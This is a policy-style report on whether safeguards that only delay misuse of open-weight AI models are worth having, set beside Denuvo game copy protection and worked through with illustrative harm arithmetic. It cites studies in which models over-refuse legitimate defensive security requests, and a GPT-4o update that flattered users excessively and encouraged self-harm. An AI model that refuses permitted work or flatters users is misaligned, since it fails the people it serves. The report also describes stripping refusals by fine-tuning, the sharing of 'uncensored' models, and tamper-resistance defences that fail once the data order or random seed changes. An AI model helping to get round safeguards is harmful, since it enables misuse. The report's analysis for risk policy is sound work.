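# Whether Safeguards That Only Delay Misuse of Open-Weight AI Models Are Worth Having

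## Why temporary copy protection is enough for a video game

Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download. Before release, they usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, but people who download the model can train the refusals away. This raises the question of whether protection is worth building when everyone involved expects it to fail. Publishers of PC games have faced a similar question for decades. They pay for copy protection that they expect pirates to break, and it can still be worth buying because a game earns most of its money in the weeks after launch and the protection only has to last that long. AI misuse may have no such early peak. This section examines why temporary protection works for games, and how well, before the report considers whether the same reasoning applies to AI. The evidence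 from games is less clear-cut than it is usually presented.

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Some developers release closed models, keeping the weights on their own servers and letting customers use the model only over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Open weights benefit researchers, small companies and hobbyists, who can study the model, adapt it, and keep their data on their own machines. But after release, the developer cannot recall the copies, see what people do with them, or close the account of someone who misuses them.

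A safeguard is anything in a model or its training that stops the model from helping with harmful tasks. The familiar kind is training the model to refuse, but a developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. Most fine-tuning is innocent (a law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts so that it drafts better ones), but it can also change a model's refusals, because they are only patterns in the weights. Tamper resistance is how much effort someone who holds the weights needs to undo a safeguard, which could be measured in hours, money or skill.

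Protection is delay-only when its makers expect somebody to break it and value it for the time it lasts. For an AI model, that time is the safeguard life, which runs from the model's release until a working version without the safeguard is available. The definition depends on availability because one skilled person can remove the safeguard and post the uncensored model for people who could never have removed it themselves. Release lag is a separate, earlier delay between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Copy protection on a game corresponds only to safeguard life, since the pirate already has the game.

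### What Denuvo sells

Anyone who buys a PC game receives the whole program, and pirates eventually get it too. Digital rights management, or DRM, is software that lets the program run only for people who have paid, so a pirate who wants to share the game needs a version in which that check no longer works. Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto, sells Anti-Tamper, which adds to the work of removing the check but doesn't prevent copying. This is tamper resistance in almost the sense just given. Once someone has removed the check, everyone else can download the resulting version, called a crack.

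Publishers plan around this. McNally (2026) explained in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* that Denuvo charges by subscription, so the bill grows for as long as the protection stays on a game, and publishers often drop it quietly after a couple of months of sales. TechSpot named Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix among the companies that use Denuvo for the launch window and remove it later. But some big titles in recent years have kept the protection indefinitely, according to KitGuru's *Pirates begin to crack major Denuvo-protected 2025 games*.

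Besides its subscription fee, Denuvo can cause problems for players. Many believe that it slows their games down, and McNally found that research on this conflicts depending on its source. On Linux, the protection can lock people out of their games altogether, as GamingOnLinux's *Denuvo DRM reportedly fully cracked open* (2026) complains. These problems affect people who bought the game but not pirates with a crack. A publisher therefore has reason to want strong protection that lasts only a short time, but it is hard to know how short that time can be.

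### What a crack costs, week by week

William Volckmann, an economist at the Institute for Private Capital at the University of North Carolina, estimated how cracks affect game revenue in his *Entertainment Computing* paper "Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games". He studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Crackers broke the protection on some games soon after launch and on others much later, and Volckmann used this difference to make his estimate.

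Publishers rarely release sales figures, so the study described in KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* used a stand-in based on the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games only, the average number of active players. Only people with the game in their Steam account can review it there, so the review count mostly excludes pirates. This measure can't give a publisher's income in dollars, but it can show how far a game's sales fall after a crack, relative to a game of the same age that still has its protection.

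The other obstacle is that games cracked early might be unusual. If crackers went for the biggest hits first, comparing early and late cracks would mix up the effect of piracy with the effect of being a hit. Volckmann looked for traits that predicted a fast crack and found none. Price and user ratings made no difference, according to heise online's *Games*, and neither did popularity, genre or gameplay, according to TechSpot. Volckmann therefore treated the date of a crack as close to random. If two similar games are in their fifth week and only one has been cracked, the gap in their sales is an estimate of the sales lost to the crack.

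Press accounts of the results give figures of 15%, 19% and 20%, which sound like one quantity but measure different things. The accounts also disagree about which is a mean and which a median. KitGuru reported the 19% figure, which is roughly how much less a game earns in each week after a crack comes out than it otherwise would. The 20% is the loss in a game's total revenue when the crack comes very early, and Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes it from the paper as a mean. The two figures are close because, when a game is cracked at launch, nearly every week of sales comes after the crack.

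TechSpot describes the 15% as the average that Denuvo saved across the 86 games, given when cracks actually appeared. heise online instead presents 15% as the mean loss, and 20% as the median loss, in the first twelve weeks after a crack. TechSpot's version fits the other figures better. KitGuru reported that the protection usually survived the first twelve weeks. A game whose protection lasted that long kept the full 20% that an immediate crack would have cost it, so if most games' protection lasted, the median saving was also 20%. Games cracked earlier kept less, which lowers the mean. If the protection lasted for three in four games and the rest were cracked immediately, the mean would be exactly 15%.

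The value of a delay depends more on when the crack comes than on the average loss. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports estimates that a crack in the release week costs a game about 20% of its total revenue, a crack six weeks after release about 5%, and a crack after twelve weeks almost nothing.

These results suggest how quickly a game's revenue arrives. Suppose a crack takes a fifth of the revenue still to come. A 5% loss at week six then means that a quarter of the revenue was still to come. This fits a curve on which the revenue still to come halves every three weeks, leaving half after three weeks, a quarter after six and a sixteenth after twelve. A crack at week twelve would then take a little over 1% of total revenue, which is close enough to zero for an estimate of this kind. On that curve, the first three weeks of protection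 save 10% of the game's total revenue, and weeks ten to twelve save about 1%. The curve is inferred from Volckmann's results, not from independent sales records, and individual games will differ greatly from it, since some go on selling for years.

The estimates depend heavily on the timing of cracks being close to random. Volckmann could test this only for traits he could observe, and only among games that cracking groups wanted at all, a qualification that Tom's Hardware also reported. If crackers were good at spotting games whose sales were about to hold up or collapse, the comparison would be off, and checking prices and genres would not reveal it. Using reviews as a stand-in for sales could also mislead, because news of a crack might change how readily buyers write reviews without changing sales. Neither problem seems large enough to overturn the basic pattern, in which early cracks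 hurt sales and late ones hardly do, but both are reasons not to rely on the difference between, say, 15% and 20%.

All 86 games carried Denuvo, so Volckmann was comparing protected games that had been cracked with protected games that had not. The 15% is therefore a gross saving, from which a publisher has to subtract the subscription fee and any sales lost to people who refuse to buy games with Denuvo. Volckmann thought publishers could remove Denuvo after three months with minimal losses, and might gain some buyers who strongly dislike DRM.

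Even in the worst case, with a free copy online from the first week, a game still earned about 80% of what it would have earned without one. Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo’s Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End* describes the long-running dispute over whether pirates would ever have paid as still open, and on Volckmann's numbers both sides are partly right. Most of the revenue never depended on the protection. The remaining fifth came from people who would take the game for free if they could have it now, but would rather pay than wait. A delay works only on these people, because pirates who are content to wait a year won't pay either way and loyal customers will pay even if a free copy is available.

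### How long Denuvo has held on recent games

Even in the years that Volckmann studied, the protection sometimes failed immediately. *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (Schneier, 2017) describes one such case. A publisher that paid for the protection had a good chance of three months without a crack, but could not know beforehand whether its own game would get them.

Games from 2025 held out longer than that for a while. The first to be cracked was Doom: The Dark Ages, released in May 2025. Insider Gaming dated the crack to 13 March 2026, about ten months after launch, when no revenue was left to protect on any reading of the sales curve. Less than a month later the same cracker, voices38, removed Denuvo completely from Resident Evil Requiem, a 2026 release that had been on sale for 41 days, or just under six weeks, according to OpenCritic's *A Denuvo Game From 2026 Has Been Fully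 Cracked By Pirates*. At Volckmann's rates a crack at that point costs about 5% of revenue, so the publisher would still have kept three quarters of the revenue that a crack puts at risk.

But some pirates were already playing Requiem. Late in 2025 they had found another way round Denuvo, a bypass that leaves the protection in the game instead of removing it, and bypasses arrive much sooner than cracks. Outlook Respawn reported that pirates got past the protection on Pragmata two days before its official release. tbreak reported that Crimson Desert took them a matter of hours, and Techopedia (2026) relayed similar reports about LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight. A Reddit thread quoted by GamingOnLinux claimed that by 26 April 2026 pirates had cracked or bypassed every Denuvo game outside virtual reality. That count is the pirates' own, but the trade press broadly accepted it, and HotHardware's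 *DRM war escalates as hackers crack Denuvo* reports that the delay has shrunk from weeks to hours.

How long the protection lasts in 2026 therefore depends on who wants the copy. People who use a bypass must accept security risks on their own computers. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) points out that some people won't, and that they keep looking for proper cracks. Denuvo still delays these people by weeks or months. Cracking remains slow, technical work, and although crackers broke six games in about a day in early September 2026, Notebookcheck observed that none was a 2026 release. For pirates who accept the risk, the delay is a few hours, and Pragmata was bypassed before its release.

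Volckmann's data end in 2022, so they can't show how this has affected sales. If players used bypasses as readily as they once used cracks, a new game would again lose about a fifth of its revenue. The security risk probably keeps the loss below that, but nobody knows by how much.

Denuvo has also fought back in ways that do not depend on the strength of the original protection. In April 2026, it and the publisher 2K reportedly began requiring some games to go online every 14 days for a new authorisation. According to VGC's *2K and Denuvo reportedly add mandatory 14-day checks to some games*, the bypass cannot defeat this check because the authorisation must come from Denuvo's servers. In September, the company sued voices38 in California over 26 games. One leading bypass group shut down later that month (Tagliaferri, 2026, *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*), though cracks kept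 coming. voices38 responded to the suit by posting that "everything will continue as normal". By late November, Denuvo had still not learned voices38's name through its requests for information, and Sobiraj (2026), in *Denuvo versus voices38*, expected it to try internet providers and cryptocurrency services next.

### What has to be true for the delay to pay

In Volckmann's period three conditions held together, and the case for a temporary lock needs all of them.

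Temporary copy protection can be enough because a game earns most of its revenue soon after release. If weekly revenue halves every three weeks, twelve weeks of protection cover about 94% of the total. If the game instead sold at a steady rate for five years, the same protection would cover less than 5%, and hardly any publisher would put up with the fees and angry customers for that.

Temporary copy protection is enough only if it lasts through the early sales period, as it used to. How long it lasts depends almost entirely on the fastest capable attacker, because everyone can use the same crack. Notebookcheck reported that until September 2026 pirates had relied almost entirely on voices38 to disable the protection. The events of 2026 show that protection can suddenly stop lasting long enough. New games presumably still earn most of their money at launch, but the protection can't secure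 that revenue if it is bypassed on release day.

A late crack does not undo earlier sales. Someone who bought the game in week two because no free copy existed does not get a refund when a crack appears in week ten. The publisher keeps the money, and the customer, who already owns the game, has no reason to pirate it. If people rented the game by the week instead, a crack in week ten would end the payments, and the delay would have earned only ten weeks' rent. Temporary protection is enough only if its gains last after it fails. People tend to leave this condition out, perhaps because it is obvious with ordinary sales, but it is far from obvious with AI.

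Players want a new game when it comes out, but a person planning a fraud or an attack wants a capability when the plan calls for it, which could be the week of the model's release or two years later. Only evidence on the timing of misuse can show which is more common. A game publisher can also strengthen its protection after release, by shipping an update or tying the game to a server. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine, in a form the user can change, so the developer has no dependable way to add a check later. The safeguard's tamper resistance is therefore fixed at release, while the people trying to remove it can keep improving their methods.

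The comparison is weakest on whether a delay prevents the harm for good. A blocked attacker may lose interest, or the police may catch him first. But he may also wait until somebody posts an uncensored version and do in month four what he could not do in month one, in which case the safeguard has delayed the harm without reducing it. He can also switch to any other model that helps about as well, whereas a player who wants Resident Evil Requiem will not settle for a different game. Which of the conditions could a released AI model meet: misuse that peaks early, a safeguard that outlasts the peak, or harm that never happens if it is delayed?

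## How a delay changes the total harm

A safeguard that holds for three months might prevent most of the misuse that would otherwise follow a model's release, or none of it, depending on how the harm is spread over time. Simple arithmetic shows why, but any number below without a named source is an illustration, not an estimate of how much misuse there really is.

The calculation starts from a harm rate, the harm that people do with a model in a given month. Risk analysts usually get this rate by multiplication. In a ransomware example from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $0.8 million of damage, for a total of about $102 million a year, or $8.5 million a month. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues,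 2025) also multiplies attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without the AI model. The remainder is the marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. All the harm rates here are marginal, because a safeguard can't prevent harm that people would have done anyway.

Suppose that misuse of an unprotected model would do $10 million of harm a month for 36 months, or $360 million in total. Suppose also that a safeguard blocks all of this misuse until somebody posts a working version of the model without it, three months after release. In practice, some skilled attackers will strip the safeguard privately on the first day, so the savings below are closer to upper limits.

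### Whether the end date moves

The three-month delay saves $30 million only if the misuse still ends in month 36. It might, if software vendors have by then fixed the flaws that the model was good at exploiting. The vendors finish on the same date whenever the safeguard breaks, so misuse runs from month 3 to month 36 and the total harm is $330 million. Harm of this kind is calendar-tied, meaning that the dates on which it can happen do not depend on the safeguard. A delay prevents whatever harm would have happened during it.

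But the 36 months might instead be the time that a certain number of people need to carry out their schemes. They start when the safeguard breaks and finish in month 39, so the total is still $360 million. This is shifted harm, which the delay postpones but does not reduce.

A simulation by Clymer and colleagues approximates how harm would begin once safeguards fail. In their model, novices begin attempts at a steady rate, and each attempt takes weeks or months. When a method that defeats all the safeguards appears, successful attempts therefore become more frequent only gradually. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the danger threshold. Delaying the method by three months would delay the same rise by three months. They simulated a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can repair the safeguards or restrict access while the risk is rising. Nobody can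 do either once the weights have been downloaded, so the risk keeps rising to its new level.

The table applies a three-month delay to several illustrative patterns of harm.

| How the harm behaves | Calculation | Effect of a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fades from the release date, with a time constant of 1.5 months | 1 − e^(−3/1.5) | 86% less harm |
| Constant, ends 6 months after release | 3/6 | 50% less |
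| Constant, ends 36 months after release | 3/36 | 8% less |
| Shifts intact | same total, later | no change |
| Shifts intact, discounted at 5% a year | 1 − 1.05^(−3/12) | about 1% less |
| Shifts, while defences halve the harm each year | 1 − 2^(−3/12) | about 16% less |
| Grows with the model's age, ends 36 months after release | (3/36)² | 0.7% less |
| Grows from the break, ends 36 months after release | 1 − (33/36)² | 16% less |
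| One possible catastrophe, 1% chance a month, ends 36 months after release | 1 − 0.99^36 against 1 − 0.99^33 | probability falls from 30% to 28% |

The fading pattern resembles the sales of a video game. With a time constant of 1.5 months, the rate of misuse roughly halves each month. If the rate is constant instead, the share of harm that a delay prevents depends on how long the misuse would have lasted. A three-month delay prevents half the harm if the misuse would have lasted six months, and a twelfth if it would have lasted three years.

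### When postponing harm also reduces it

Economists usually discount later costs, counting a loss next year as somewhat less than the same loss today. At a rate of 5% a year, delaying a whole stream of harm by three months lowers its present value by about 1%. The choice of rate has been contentious in the United States. A revision of the federal guidance for weighing costs and benefits lowered the government's central rate from 3% to 2% (*Circular A-4*, 2025), but the government rescinded it in January 2025 (Cordes, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026). *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, uses 7%. For a three-month delay, the choice hardly matters, since the present value of the harm falls by 0.5% at the lowest of these rates and 1.7% at the highest.

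The 1% may also not be a reduction at all, since the same people suffer the same harm a little later. Climate policy has a similar argument about carbon that is stored for a few decades and then released. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Methods that equate temporary carbon storage with permanent CO2 emission reductions* (2023) objects that discounting makes a postponed emission look like a partly avoided one, although long-term warming depends mainly on cumulative emissions. Groom and Venmans defend temporary storage in *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions*, arguing that it cools the planet while it lasts and that repeating it is equivalent to a permanent solution. It can also have permanent effects, through what people learn or by making a climate tipping point less likely. An AI developer can't repeat the delay on copies that people have already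 downloaded, but the delay could still have lasting effects, most likely through better defences.

If defences improve enough each year to halve the damage from a given attack, an attack delayed by three months does 84% of the damage it would have done. The formula is the same as for discounting, but here the 16% reduction is harm prevented, rather than later harm being given less weight. This benefit depends on defences improving over time whether or not the safeguard has been broken. If defenders only start work once they see attacks, the delay postpones their work too, and they are no better prepared for the later attacks than they would have been for the earlier ones.

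Defences can also arrive all at once. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) considers whether faster science is desirable if it also makes engineered pandemics possible sooner. He notes that slower science would delay such pandemics, and could prevent them entirely if AI meanwhile produced technologies that removed the threat. A short delay that lasts until such a defence arrives prevents all the harm that was still to come, but the same delay a year earlier might prevent hardly any.

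Shifted harm also shrinks if some of the people the safeguard stopped never try again. Laws that make buyers wait for a handgun are a fairly clean test of this, because the buyers do eventually get the gun. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) used changes in US state laws since 1970 to estimate that waiting periods cut gun homicides by roughly 17%, which they attribute to a cooling-off effect. However, *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes the evidence on homicides as limited and finds better support for an effect on suicides. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that rated the evidence on suicides "moderate".

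Criminologists have studied whether making burglary, theft and other crimes harder to commit prevents them or only displaces them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing summarises a 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers, which found displacement in 26% of the instances where evaluators looked for it. Displacement to another time was the most common kind, at 36%. These percentages measure how often evaluators saw any displacement, not how much crime moved, but they suggest that blocked offenders often don't return. They don't show whether offenders would stay away after somebody announced online that the barrier was gone, and an impulsive shooting is a poor model for a planned cyberattack. When a blocked attacker gives up, the safeguard has removed the harm instead of delaying it. If a third of the blocked attempts come back later, a safeguard that blocked $30 million of harm has removed $20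 million.

### Misuse that grows, and attackers who wait

Misuse might also increase as a model gets older, because people build tools around it and share instructions. Suppose misuse grows in proportion to the model's age and stops in month 36. The first three months then account for only 0.7% of the total, so a safeguard that covers only those months is close to useless.

The result changes if misuse can't start growing until the safeguard breaks, which is plausible when nobody can develop a criminal tool on a model that refuses to cooperate. Misuse then has 33 months to grow instead of 36. The total falls by 16% because the delay in effect removes the last three months of growth, when misuse would have been heaviest. But if misuse comes in a burst that follows the break and dies down within weeks, a three-month delay doesn't reduce the total. Even with a fixed end in month 36, the whole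 burst still happens before then.

The examples so far assume that attackers start at their usual pace after the safeguard is broken. They might instead prepare while it holds and all attack once it breaks. In the example with $10 million of harm a month, the $30 million of blocked harm would occur in month 4, on top of that month's usual $10 million. The total over 36 months would still be $360 million, so the safeguard would not have reduced it.

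The delay could even increase the total harm if a surge of attacks is harder to handle than a steady flow. Suppose security teams can cope with $20 million of attacks a month, and attacks beyond this do twice their normal damage. Month 4 then costs $60 million instead of $40 million, and the total rises to $380 million, about 6% more than with no safeguard. If half of the waiting attackers lose interest, month 4 costs $30 million and the total is $350 million, about 3% less than with no safeguard. Whether the safeguard reduces the total harm therefore depends on a fairly modest change in how attackers behave.

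### A single catastrophe

Some of the worst misuse would be a single event, such as an engineered epidemic. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe each month for 36 months. The chance of avoiding one for the whole period is 0.99^36, or about 70%, which leaves a 30% chance of catastrophe. If a safeguard removes the risk for the first three months, 33 months of risk remain and the chance falls to 28%. The drop is about two percentage points, slightly less than the three points given by adding the monthly risks removed, because in some of the cases where the safeguard prevents an early catastrophe, another would happen later.

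Philosophers who study existential risk distinguish state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, comes from being in a dangerous condition and grows with the time spent in it. A step risk comes from a transition and generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The 1% a month is a state risk, so the delay helps by shortening the exposure. If the danger came mostly when an uncensored model first appeared and a few determined people tried it, it would be a step risk, and a three-month delay would not change the probability of harm.

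Published estimates are far below 1% a month, a rate that compounds to about 11% a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters before and after a trial in which access to mid-2025 AI models did not significantly help novices with laboratory work. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

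Even small probabilities can justify a delay when the event is bad enough. A rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% adds 1.2 percentage points a year, so three months account for 0.3 points, or at least 300 expected deaths. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a much larger estimate. Greenblatt guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. A safeguard that blocked all such help for three months would prevent about 25,000 of those expected deaths. This assumes that the delay doesn't change when the risk ends, which fits Greenblatt's expectation that the risk will disappear once biodefence is far better than it is now.

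### The effective delay

The delay so far has been as long as the safeguard lasted. But an attacker can also switch to an adequate substitute, meaning another model or tool that serves him about as well for the task. He can begin on whichever date comes first, the day somebody posts an unprotected version of this model or the day an unprotected substitute appears elsewhere. Counting both from release:

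**Effective delay = the smaller of the safeguard life and the time until an unprotected adequate substitute appears.**

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes a similar minimum in a wider welfare model. If a safeguard lasts 12 months but an equal, unprotected model arrives in month 5, the effective delay is five months. If harm is constant and ends in month 36, the safeguard removes 14% of the total, compared with 33% if no such model had arrived before the safeguard failed. Making the safeguard last 24 months would not reduce the harm further. If an equal, unprotected model is already available on release day, the effective delay is zero, however good the safeguard is.

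Attackers can misuse a protected substitute only after its safeguard breaks. If the rival model arrives in month 5 with a safeguard that lasts four months, attackers can use it from month 9, and the effective delay rises from five months to nine. The benefit of one developer's safeguard therefore depends on what other developers do. Each developer can truthfully say that an equally capable model without safeguards already exists and that its own release adds little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up over time to a large increase in overall risk.

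Uncertainty shortens the effective delay further. Suppose the safeguard is equally likely to last two months or ten, and a substitute is equally likely, independently, to appear after two months or ten. Each averages six months. But the effective delay is ten months only if both take ten months, which happens one time in four, and otherwise it is two. The effective delay therefore averages four months, and a planner who compares only the two averages will overestimate it.

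### What the safeguard costs

Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, because models often can't distinguish their requests from an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Borges, Price and Levinson, 2026) examined 2,390 real examples from a US collegiate competition in which students defend computer networks. Models refused legitimate defensive requests 2.72 times as often when the wording contained security-sensitive keywords as when it was neutral. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack. Such refusals slow the defensive work that could make a delay worthwhile. Users can remove refusals from an open-weight model, so the refusals mainly hinder defenders who lack the skill or permission to remove them.

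Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has a different drawback, since it can also remove useful abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, left a language model's general capabilities unaffected. The loss can be greater for specialised models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, and larger models lost more. Researchers with good reasons to study viruses lose those abilities too, and either they or an attacker could restore them for under $100 of computing.

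*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back a whole model does harm in another way, by widening the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI that everyone else has. A safeguard on a model that is already public withholds only certain kinds of help, so it should usually do much less harm. The developer also has to pay for research and testing, although the same work may benefit several later models. The researchers could have spent that time on defences instead.

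Suppose all these costs come to $10 million for the model whose misuse does $10 million of harm a month. If the harm is calendar-tied and ends in month 36, a three-month delay saves $30 million, well above the cost. If the harm instead shifts later while defences halve it each year, the delay saves about $24 million. If the harm shifts and the only gain comes from discounting later harm by 5% a year, the delay saves about $4 million, less than the safeguard costs. If an equally capable model without the safeguard appears after one month, the calendar-tied saving drops to $10 million, which just covers the cost.

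## The case that delay only moves the harm to a later date

Sceptics of safeguards that only delay misuse expect almost all of the harm to happen anyway, only later. They argue that a dangerous ability stays dangerous for years and that nobody can recall the weights that contain it. Somebody will eventually remove the safeguard and share the result, and everyone who was waiting can then misuse the model. The developer may also have released the model only because it had the safeguard. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing models with their safeguards removed, finds "few ways to defend open-weight models but many ways to compromise their safety". A forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, concludes that classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's answers for dangerous content, "cannot provide meaningful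 protection against misuse in open models", because people who run a model on their own hardware can switch the classifier off.

People usually argue this view in pieces, and those who accept the same pieces often want opposite policies.

### Dangerous knowledge keeps its value

Help with growing a pathogen keeps its appeal over time, unlike a new game. *Public Weights?*, a blog post about models that anyone can download, predicts that once these models make an attack easy enough, "some troll or committed zealot will go for it". The date depends on when such a person turns up, which could be at any time. Greenblatt, in *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, expects the danger to grow with time, as scientists design more dangerous viruses and the designs become public or easy to work out.

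But even if an ability lasts for years, delay can still prevent harm that is only possible before a certain date. Some hacking is limited in this way, because attackers can exploit a software flaw only until the vendor fixes it, and a safeguard doesn't postpone the fix. Knowledge of how to grow a virus doesn't expire like this, so the sceptics' case is stronger for biology than for hacking.

### Weights that nobody can withdraw

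In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, likewise wrote in July 2026 that released weights "cannot be withdrawn".

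A safeguard on a released model therefore has to withstand techniques that nobody has invented yet. Something similar has happened with facial recognition. Fawkes, a tool with more than 500,000 downloads, slightly alters people's photos before they post them. A recognition system that trains on the altered photos should then fail to recognise the same people in ordinary pictures. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that users alter each photo only once, while a company that has collected the photos can try again with every new recognition system. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and by March 2021 a newer system called MagFace could defeat it, even if the company using MagFace had never heard of Fawkes. Old photos also remain useful, because a system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise that person at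 30. Improving Fawkes doesn't protect photos that companies already hold, and a developer likewise can't fix a model it has already released by putting a stronger safeguard on the next one.

The comparison shows that fixed protection eventually fails, which anyone who builds delay-only protection already accepts. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards on any model, so developers can only hope to make the work sufficiently onerous. Fawkes users wanted lasting privacy, so eight months was a failure for them, but it might be plenty for a model safeguard if people used the time well. Even though the developer can't change a released model, others can still make it harder to misuse. Greenblatt thinks that companies which make DNA to order could remove most of the early risk from AI-assisted bioweapons by screening orders and customers much more strictly.

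### One break is enough

Removing a safeguard takes some skill, but using a model from which somebody else has removed it takes very little. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a Substack essay, reminds readers that they can download a version "where someone else has already done this for you". In a 2025 talk, Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, described searching Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, for the words "uncensored" and "abliterated". The search turned up some 7,000 models that people had deliberately stripped of safeguards. Hundreds of them are versions of gpt-oss, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

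This makes the safeguard life much shorter than the time a typical attacker would need. Suppose a skilled person has a 1% chance each week of removing a safeguard. Working alone, he needs 100 weeks on average, and a developer who hired him as a tester would probably think the safeguard excellent. If 100 such people work independently and each would post the result, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given week is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and the average wait falls to about a week and a half. Once a copy is posted, the safeguard no longer protects against anyone who can find and run it.

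The argument assumes that somebody able to remove the safeguard also wants to publish the result. This is easy to believe for refusals, which annoy plenty of people with no criminal plans. It is less obvious when the developer left virology out of the training data. Few hobbyists have a reason to collect the missing material, train the model on it and post the result, so a public copy might take much longer to appear, although one person would be enough to produce it.

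Running a downloaded model also takes computing power and tooling. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, accuses critics of open weights of overlooking this, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has about 753 billion parameters, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, far too many for an ordinary home computer. That will put off a bored teenager, but a criminal group can rent the hardware.

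### Attackers with time to spare

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a company facing Fawkes could "just wait" for better technology. Someone planning a serious attack could likewise wait for other people to remove a model's safeguards. If he expects to prepare for a year, he loses little by getting the unprotected version in month four.

Most would-be attackers seem to be less capable than this. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology from a model, through data filtering or unlearning, could cut the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism to a half or a third. A terrorist could fine-tune the knowledge back in, but Greenblatt hopes that this would be annoying enough to matter and might work less well.

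That is a large benefit to expect from annoyance, and much of it would disappear once somebody posted a good restored copy, because terrorists would no longer have to do the work themselves. The number of people put off can also be a poor guide to the harm prevented. Greenblatt's estimate of deaths depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. If only one in ten would-be attackers could have succeeded, a safeguard that stopped the other nine might prevent far less than nine tenths of the expected deaths. Impatient amateurs matter more in a crime like fraud, where many small offences add up.

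A patient attacker may also find that defences have improved by the time he can misuse the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues for holding a model back on this basis, since a model too risky today can become less so as the world prepares. Amodei doubts that this will help much in biology. He worries that capable models could quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If a defence took two years to build, a three-month safeguard would cover only an eighth of that time.

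### When a strong safeguard leads to a worse release

The other arguments imply that a delay might achieve nothing, but the argument from false assurance is that a safeguard can do harm. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worried about people who put their photos online only because they trusted Fawkes, and who ended up with less privacy than if the tool had never existed.

An AI developer could make the same mistake. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced a safeguard called TAR, describes such research as "crucial for enabling ongoing deployment" of open-weight models. That is a benefit if the safeguards work, but tests can make them look stronger than they are. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and another safeguard, RepNoise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model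 still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and repeated the attack five times, changing nothing else, the defence could fail. TAR's developers had tested it against 28 attacks, but it too could fail when the only change to the attack was its random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Qi and colleagues warn that flawed tests create a "false sense of security" that affects decisions about release.

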